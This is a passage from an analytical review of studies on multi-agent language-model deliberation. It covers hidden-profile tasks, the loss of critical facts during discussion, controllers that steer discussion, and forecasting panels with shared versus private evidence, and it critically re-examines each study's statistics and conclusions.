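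Models that reasoned better didn't reliably pool information better. The GPT-5 models solved most tasks when given full information, but their groups did little better than groups of smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three hand-written tasks rose from 10.8 percent after five rounds to 23.3 percent after fifteen, then fell to 13.3 percent after twenty. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks.

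Li and colleagues tested whether agents could use the facts once they had them by adding each agent's information to its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. Unlike Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants, these agents readily changed their answers after seeing all the facts. The starting figures look oddly low, because GPT-4.1 scored 32.1 percent on the benchmark's four-agent tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 percent on all 65 tasks. The true gain may therefore be smaller, but it would still be large.

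The instructions probably made pooling facts harder. They limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that other agents might have different facts. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 that others might have different facts, its accuracy on the three tasks rose from 23.3 to 36.7 percent. Telling it to share everything raised accuracy to 46.7 percent.

A short procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes. On the same 18 tasks, the procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 72.7 percent.

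### Facts that disappear during discussion

Even facts that agents have already mentioned can drop out of a discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 broke each story into short facts and marked those that could change someone's judgment as critical. Human annotators agreed with these labels about 77 percent of the time. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting yes-or-no position, then wrote a post that included those facts. In three further rounds, the agents read each other's posts and updated their own.

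The table shows the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned, for news stories where all agents could read each other's posts. Before the first round, the figure was almost exactly 100.

| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |

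Across all models, topics and ways of connecting them, agents lost between 22 and 73 percent of critical facts while moving toward the same position. GPT-4.1 agents lost 68 percent of the critical facts in discussion, but only 19 percent when they revised their news posts alone. Most of the loss therefore came from reading other posts, although summarising any long text might have had a similar effect.

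After the first post, each agent's prompt contained its own previous post and the others' posts, but not its original facts. Once a fact had dropped out of every post, therefore, no agent could bring it back. A system that kept each agent's facts in that agent's prompt might lose far fewer facts. The study counts only what agents write, so a missing fact could also have influenced an agent's position earlier.

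Wan and colleagues also report that agents lost 61 to 85 percent of their own critical facts, but that figure exaggerates the loss. They calculate retention by dividing the number of assigned facts an agent still mentions by the total number of facts it was assigned or now mentions. An agent that keeps its four facts and adds four from its peers therefore scores 50 percent, as if it had forgotten half of what it knew.

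Losing facts probably harmed some decisions. In a separate test, groups were wrong 19.2 percent of the time on moral questions with a clear answer, even though a single model had judged all of them correctly from the full story. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied, but they kept about as few facts as before. A panel of three different models kept 59.8 percent of critical facts, close to the 56.2 percent average for panels that each used only one of those models, so mixing models may not have helped.

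In 59 to 76 percent of cases, the group's final majority matched the answer the same model gave on its own after reading the whole background. Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion pulls groups back toward the model's prior, the position it tends to take regardless of the discussion. But a group that pooled its facts perfectly would presumably also match the model's solo answer nearly every time, so the match rate doesn't show whether groups returned to the prior or pooled their facts successfully. Asking the model the question without the background would measure its prior better.

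### Steering the discussion toward missing facts

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, proposed a method that uses confidence to decide what a group should discuss next. In every round, each agent gives a probability for every option, and a controller that doesn't answer the question itself takes the following steps:

1. It measures how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, and whether the last message added new evidence or repeated old points.
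2. It chooses whether to challenge the leading answer, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, request a new fact, or invite evidence from an agent that has said little.
3. It picks a speaker. Challenges and questions about disagreement go to the agent furthest from the group's average, and requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least.
4. After the message, the agents update their probabilities and the process repeats. At the end, they vote.

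In the first few rounds only, the controller treats high confidence with little new evidence as a warning sign. If the group's average probability for its leading answer is above 70 percent and the last message scores below 0.3 for new evidence, the controller calculates a warning score by multiplying that probability by one minus the evidence score. For example, a group at 85 percent after a message that scored 0.1 gets a warning score of 0.77.

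On HiddenBench, the simplest controller, which follows fixed rules, averaged 84.3 percent accuracy with 15 open models. Groups that spoke in a fixed order averaged 28.5 percent, and single agents with all the facts averaged 73.1 percent. The problem also affected DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is newer than any model in the original benchmark tests. It was right 95.4 percent of the time when it had all the facts but only 43.1 percent of the time after an ordinary discussion, and it solved every task with the rule-based controller.

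Much of the gain may come from asking for facts rather than from choosing when to ask. Babu and colleagues prompted every speaker to share relevant evidence and to say clearly when it rules out an option, but they didn't test a fixed speaking order with the same prompts. The short procedure in the HiddenBench study reached 73 to 80 percent without a controller. The comparison with full information is also uneven, because the single agents answered without discussion. On a second benchmark, about planning group trips, groups using ordinary discussion were right 49.8 percent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right only 36.6 percent of the time. Full-information accuracy is therefore not always an upper limit, and errors can be separated into reasoning and pooling errors only when a model can handle all the facts at once.

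Consilience can also add a statistical check on the controller's choices. It tries every possible action in a separate copy of the discussion and measures how much worse the proposed action scores than the best one. It accepts the proposal if the gap is within a threshold fitted on past discussions. The guarantee applies to the controller's own score for the state of the discussion, not to the correctness of the final answer. Since the system has already tried every action, it could simply take the best one. On the 12 models tested both ways, the rule-based controller averaged 83 percent with the check and 82 percent without it, although the results with the check seem to cover only 45 of the 65 tasks.

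### More agreement from less evidence

None of these studies shows whether confidence was calibrated. Stasser and Titus recorded preferences, decisions and what people remembered, and Li and colleagues recorded votes and written reasons. Wan and colleagues recorded positions and facts, and their Brier score compares the group's votes with the model's own answer, not with the truth. Babu and colleagues collected probabilities from every agent in every round but reported only accuracy.

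The results do show that discussion can make a system more confident in a wrong answer if it uses the share of votes as its confidence. In Stasser and Titus's groups, such a system would have put 61 percent on the wrong candidate before discussion and 75 percent after it. In Wan and colleagues' discussions, it would also have grown more confident as the facts disappeared. Stated confidence might well rise too, since the agents in Vamosi and Forkert's discussions became much surer once they agreed. However, nobody has reported measurements of this in a hidden-profile task with known answers.

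Recalibration on ordinary questions wouldn't protect against this kind of error. If unanimous panels have been right 90 percent of the time, a fitted formula will assign about 90 percent to the next unanimous answer. In a hidden profile, agents often agree because they have all seen the same misleading facts, and before discussion the models on HiddenBench were right at most 22 percent of the time. The formula would have to account for which facts the group had discussed as well as how many agents agreed.

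Hidden-profile tasks would be a good way to test confidence, because the researcher knows who holds each fact and can see when an agent mentions it. The probabilities Babu and colleagues collected could already show whether agents become less sure of the wrong answer after a private fact appears, and whether they become surer of it when a peer repeats a shared one. In the example with two candidates, confidence in B should fall from 67 to 11 percent as agents reveal the six private facts, and should stay the same when someone repeats one of the five facts everyone knew.

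## Forecasting panels with shared and with private evidence

Hidden-profile tasks are designed so that private facts decide the answer. Evidence about real events is messier, because documents overlap, many are irrelevant, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Two studies compared forecasting panels whose members all saw the same evidence with panels whose members saw different evidence, and scored their probabilities against what happened.

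### Three models on Metaculus questions

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested panels of three language models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament for AI forecasters on the website Metaculus. Diverse panels combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and homogeneous panels had three copies of one of these. Gemini summarised public comments on each question into three separate pieces of information. The agents on a panel either all received all three pieces or each received a different one. They forecast alone, read each other's forecasts and reasons once, and forecast again. The panel's forecast was the median.

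The study's main score is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.69, and a forecast of 1 percent for an event that happens scores 4.6.

| Panel | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, separate information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Diverse, shared information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
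| Homogeneous, separate information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Homogeneous, shared information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

The improvement of 0.020 means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 60.6 to 61.8 percent. It is the only significant result, and Schneider and Schramm didn't correct for running four tests. The usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. With Brier scores the p-value is 0.014, also above that threshold.

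The contrast between diverse and homogeneous panels is a little stronger. With shared information, their changes in log loss differ by 0.040, with a standard error of about 0.016 if the two changes are unrelated. But nearly all the harm in the homogeneous group came from panels of Gemini copies, whose log loss rose by 0.052, while GPT-5's rose by 0.009 and Claude's fell by 0.002. Gemini's panels also had the worst scores before discussion, so diverse panels may have helped mainly by showing a weaker forecaster better forecasts.

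Using the median could also account for part of the gain. Suppose three agents forecast 90, 80 and 20 percent, so the median is 80. If they all move to their average, the median drops to about 63 percent, even if no agent used the others' reasons. The study did not compare discussion with averaging the independent forecasts or with having each agent reconsider alone.

Discussion had no clear effect on calibration. In all four conditions, the curves plotting forecasts against actual frequencies before and after discussion mostly overlap. The largest difference is at a single point near 80 percent, for homogeneous panels with shared information. With about 200 questions spread over the whole scale, one point can easily move by chance.

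The study also can't show what private evidence contributes, because the evidence didn't measurably help the agents that had it. In the diverse panels, agents with all three pieces of information had a log loss 0.038 lower before discussion than agents with none (standard error 0.039). In the homogeneous panels, the difference was 0.008. If a fact doesn't improve the forecast of the agent that holds it, sharing it probably won't improve other agents' forecasts. These comparisons are imprecise, though, so the evidence could still have a benefit larger than the effect of discussion itself.

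### Why counting answers adds nothing on average

Researchers often explain the poor results of homogeneous panels with a theorem from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). The theorem concerns the counting model from the first section, in which an agent keeps a tally for each possible answer. It states that the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its present value.

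The proof is short. Suppose an agent's tallies add up to S, and a share p of that belongs to the right answer. The agent then sees n answers. If the agents that gave them also hold an average belief of p in the right answer, about np of the n answers will be right on average. The expected new share is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The proof relies on two rules of the model: each agent answers at random in proportion to its tallies, and it adds exactly one for every answer it sees, whatever reasons or confidence come with that answer. It also assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, itself included. Identical agents that all see each other meet this condition, but it can fail when agents see only their neighbours, for example in a ring of four. If agents with different beliefs all see each other and start with equally large tallies, individual beliefs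 can drift toward the group's, but the pooled belief is still a martingale.

Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of five small models stayed roughly flat over five rounds of debate on most benchmarks, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 49 to 40 percent on formal logic. Their accuracy series also seems to begin after the first exchange, which leaves out the largest change. On arithmetic problems, Qwen was right 81 percent of the time when it answered alone and 54 percent in the first round of the series, whereas a martingale would have stayed near 81 percent.

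Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't determine calibration, because it fixes only the average belief in the right answer. Suppose an agent puts 70 percent on the right answer to every yes-or-no question and always gives its leading answer. It is right every time but only 70 percent confident, so its expected calibration error is 0.30. Discussion then moves its belief in the right answer to 90 percent on half the questions and 50 percent on the other half, which leaves the average at 70 percent. The agent is still right on every question in the first half, but it has to guess in the second and is right on only half of those. Its calibration error has fallen to 0.05, and its accuracy has dropped to 75 percent.

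Calibration can just as easily get worse, as it did when the three agents in the first section counted each other's guesses as evidence.

The theorem constrains the Brier score if an agent's confidence equals the belief that the theoretical model assigns to it. On a yes-or-no question, the score is (1 − p)², where p is the agent's belief in the correct answer, and its average equals (1 − average p)² plus the variance of p. Because p is a martingale, its average stays constant and its variance can't shrink from one round to the next, so the expected Brier score can't improve. In the example it rises from 0.09 to 0.13. But a real language model's stated confidence may have little to do with a tally like the one in the theoretical model, and real models also read reasons. Zhu and colleagues showed that the result changes when agents give more weight to confident answers and more confident answers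 are more likely to be correct.

The theorem doesn't involve evidence, so agents with private documents would also gain nothing on average if they only counted each other's answers. Whether private evidence helps depends on what the agents send each other.

### When a probability can stand in for the evidence

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows when exchanging probabilities is enough. In one of its tasks, three agents each have a private sensor reading that is right 70 percent of the time, and all three see the same inspection of the machine. The sensors' errors are independent given whether the machine is faulty, so the agents' probabilities are all the panel needs, as long as the formula that combines them counts the shared inspection only once. With two Qwen3.5 models, combining them this way gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

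In another example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. If each type is equally likely, both agents give a match a 50 percent probability, whichever type they see. Exchanging those probabilities leaves the log loss at 0.69, while exchanging the connector types reduces it to zero. In a larger version with capacities and temperatures, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the specifications gave it in all 60.

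Chu and Shen could also predict how much log loss increases when agents send only probabilities. For the larger Qwen model, the increase was within 0.020 of the theoretical value in nine versions of a task with sensors and code bits. But agents that are allowed to send facts don't always send the right ones. In a task where one agent had to tell another which entry to look up in a table, a small Gemma model left out that request in 32 of 50 exchanges.

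News evidence probably falls between these cases. Two probabilities can summarize two reports that each make an event more likely, but when one document gives a deadline and another reports a delay, a single forecast has to take both into account.

### InfoDelphi

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind HiddenBench) built a panel around this idea. They published it in July 2026 and revised it substantially in December. The revised system, InfoDelphi, uses three copies of GPT-5.4-mini:

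1. A keyword search ranks the documents by how well they match the question. The top half goes to every agent, and the system deals out the rest in turn. With 20 documents, each agent gets ten public ones and three or four private ones.
2. Each agent gives a probability and reasons that cite particular documents.
3. Each agent reads the others' reasons, but not their probabilities, and forecasts again. Every agent also receives the full text of any private document that someone cited.
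4. The system averages the three new probabilities and applies a fixed shrinkage formula.

Private documents therefore stay private only until an agent finds them worth citing.

The main test set, PolyGym, has 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between September and December 2025, with up to 20 documents each. A second set has 231 questions from the forecasting benchmark FutureX. The closest comparison is a debate in which all three agents read every document and see each other's probabilities and reasons.

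Before shrinkage, the panel with private evidence had a Brier score of 0.1647 on PolyGym, and the debate with identical evidence had 0.1815. Only 58 of the 250 events happened, so a constant forecast of 23 percent would have scored 0.178. The debate did slightly worse than the constant forecast, and the panel with private evidence did modestly better.

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.757 for the split panel and 0.711 for the debate. AUC is calculated like the AUROC in earlier sections, but it ranks events instead of answers, so it is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. Suppose a panel gives 60 and 20 percent to two events that happen, and 10 percent to one that doesn't. Both events that happen rank above the third, so the AUC is 1. As answers, these forecasts are a right "yes" at 60 percent confidence, a wrong "no" at 80 and a right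 "no" at 90. The wrong answer's confidence is between those of the two right ones, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.5.

The higher AUC suggests that the split panel is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It doesn't establish that the panel is more confident when its answers are correct. Because only 58 of the events happened, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the gap between the two panels.

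In the July version, Li and colleagues sorted forecasts by their distance from 50 percent, a measure closer to confidence in answers. Forecasts in the quarter nearest 50 percent fell on the correct side 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 94.7 percent for the most extreme quarter. Confidence therefore helped predict accuracy, but they don't report the same breakdown for forecasts made before discussion or for agents with identical evidence.

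### More spread, with no loss of confidence

In the July experiments, splitting the evidence among the agents made them disagree more but didn't make them more cautious. The variance among their forecasts was 1.7 times as high as with identical evidence, but individual forecasts were on average about 36 points from 50 percent in both cases. Discussion then cut the variance by 73 percent in the split panel and by at least 90 percent in the panel with identical evidence. So the split panel doesn't show the deflation that Shi found in the Manifold study, at least in individual agents' forecasts. The panel's average can still be less extreme, because forecasts on opposite sides of 50 percent partly cancel.

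Li and colleagues expect this disagreement to help because it makes the agents' errors less correlated. In their model, each document has an independent error with variance s², and an agent's forecast error is the average of the errors in the documents it reads. The correlation between two agents' errors then equals the public share of each agent's documents, which is 0.75 with three agents and half of all documents public. The model implies that splitting the evidence lowers the error variance of the panel's average by 17 percent. The December version describes the actual error correlation only in words, so we can't compare it with the predicted 0.75.

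The 17 percent figure also compares the split panel with one whose agents all read the same two-thirds of the documents. In the experiment, the agents with identical evidence read all of them. Under the model, that full-evidence panel has an error variance of s²/N for N documents, and the split panel has 1.25 s²/N, because its average gives a public document three times as much weight as a private one. By this reasoning, splitting the evidence should make the average before discussion worse because each agent knows less, even though the agents' errors are less correlated.

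If splitting the documents among agents does help, the reason must be something the model leaves out. Agents don't weigh documents evenly, and one vivid but irrelevant article can mislead every agent that reads it. An agent may also find a shorter list of documents easier to use.

### The same shrinkage for every method

InfoDelphi's final step is the pull toward 30 percent described earlier, which is stronger for forecasts above 30. Any method could use this formula, and Li and colleagues applied it unchanged to all nine of their baselines. These are the Brier scores for the split panel and three of them:

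| Method | PolyGym, raw | PolyGym, shrunk | FutureX, raw | FutureX, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.2063 | 0.1738 | 0.2611 | 0.2158 |
| Average of five independent forecasts | 0.1965 | 0.1706 | 0.2713 | 0.2218 |
| Debate with identical evidence | 0.1815 | 0.1650 | 0.2433 | 0.2064 |
| Split panel | 0.1647 | 0.1575 | 0.2212 | 0.2006 |

Shrinkage improved a single agent's score more than debate did on both PolyGym and FutureX. On PolyGym, it improved the score from 0.2063 to 0.1738, while debate without shrinkage reached only 0.1815. FutureX is the fairer test because the researchers chose the shrinkage formula after looking at PolyGym.

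The split panel's lead over the debate is much smaller when shrinkage is applied to both. The paper's main significance test compares the split panel's score after shrinkage with the debate's score before shrinkage, which gives a gap of 0.0240 on PolyGym. The gap between raw scores is 0.0168. When both are shrunk, the gap is 0.0076, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0154 in the split panel's favour to 0.0003 against it. On FutureX the corresponding gaps are 0.0427, 0.0221 and 0.0058, and the last could easily be due to chance.

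More than half of the raw advantage therefore came from the debate's greater overconfidence about events happening, which a fixed formula can remove. The remainder could be a real gain in information. The AUC also suggests this, since a correction that preserves the order of the forecasts can't change it. The split panel also kept a significant lead over four of the nine baselines on PolyGym and six on FutureX. But a correction fitted separately to each method would be a better test than one formula for all of them, and it might close more of the gap, because the debate's forecasts were further off to begin with.

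### Private evidence, hidden numbers or discussion

Unlike agents in the debate, agents in the split panel have private documents and don't see each other's probabilities. An ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time, helps separate the effects of these two differences. The scores are raw Brier scores.

| Panel | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Identical evidence, numbers shown | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
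| Identical evidence, numbers hidden | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Private evidence, numbers hidden | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

On PolyGym, hiding the numbers accounts for almost the whole gain, and private evidence adds only 0.0002. On FutureX, private evidence improves the score by 0.0214, and hiding the numbers by only 0.0007. Nothing in the design explains why the results differ so much between the two sets, and with about 240 questions in each, much of the difference could be due to chance. In the version with identical evidence and hidden numbers, the models also passed on longer reasons than in the ordinary debate, which may have helped on PolyGym.

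Seeing other agents' numbers could harm forecasts by anchoring agents on them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Polymarket experiment, where all the agents had the same information, produced a result consistent with this. Besides the debate described earlier, they tested a panel that kept revising until its forecasts were within five points of each other. It had the worst Brier score of their five setups, at 0.181, and the lowest resolution, at 0.094. However, the differences in Brier score weren't significant after correction for multiple tests, and the pressure to agree may have affected the panel's forecasts more than seeing the numbers did.

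Discussion contributed little to the revised InfoDelphi. Without the second round, the split panel scored 0.1698 on PolyGym, 0.0051 worse than with it, and the difference wasn't significant. The second round also gave every agent the cited documents, so the arguments may account for only part of that small gain.

The July version reported a much larger improvement from discussion, from 0.206 to 0.178, on an earlier set of 375 questions. That result came from a single run, and over three runs the score after discussion averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. One run with all documents public scored 0.193, so the July data don't clearly show a benefit from private evidence either. Agents that exchanged only numbers scored 0.211, slightly worse than agents that didn't talk, and a third round of discussion worsened the score from 0.178 to 0.196. The July system gave extreme forecasts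 more weight. With a plain average instead, it scored 0.196, close to the 0.202 of the debate with identical evidence.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to credit private evidence. The question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" on *Saturday Night Live*. Two agents began at 68 and 72 percent because a recent interview transcript contained the word, and the third began at 22 percent. After they exchanged reasons, all three gave forecasts between 23 and 28 percent. Carpenter didn't say the word. In the debate with identical evidence, the agents settled on 68 percent.

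Li and colleagues attribute the correction to splitting the evidence among the agents. But both mistaken agents cited the same transcript in the first round, and private sets don't overlap, so the transcript must have been shared with all three agents. The others changed their minds because of the argument that a particular word is unlikely to come up in one short broadcast, which any agent could have made from the shared documents. It seems that sharing reasons helped in this case, and that it was better to leave out the numerical forecasts, which would have shown two agents against one.

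Splitting evidence among agents can't help when all of it misleads in the same way. Another question was whether Starbucks would say "comparable sales" on an earnings call. The company's documents use "comparable store sales", which didn't count. All three agents started at 94 percent or higher and stayed above 90 percent after discussion. Shrinkage lowered the final forecast to 62 percent, which reduced the penalty even though no agent had noticed the mistake.

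The most useful missing result is the score of agents with identical evidence before they talk. The closest available figure is the 0.1965 for the average of five independent forecasts, which may have used different instructions. If the two are comparable, splitting the documents improved PolyGym forecasts by about 0.027 before any discussion, and discussion then helped agents with identical evidence more than those with private evidence. Li and colleagues argue the opposite. They could check this without running another experiment, because every debate begins with independent forecasts. To find out whether hiding numbers matters when the evidence is private, they would still need a panel whose agents have different documents and see each other's numbers.
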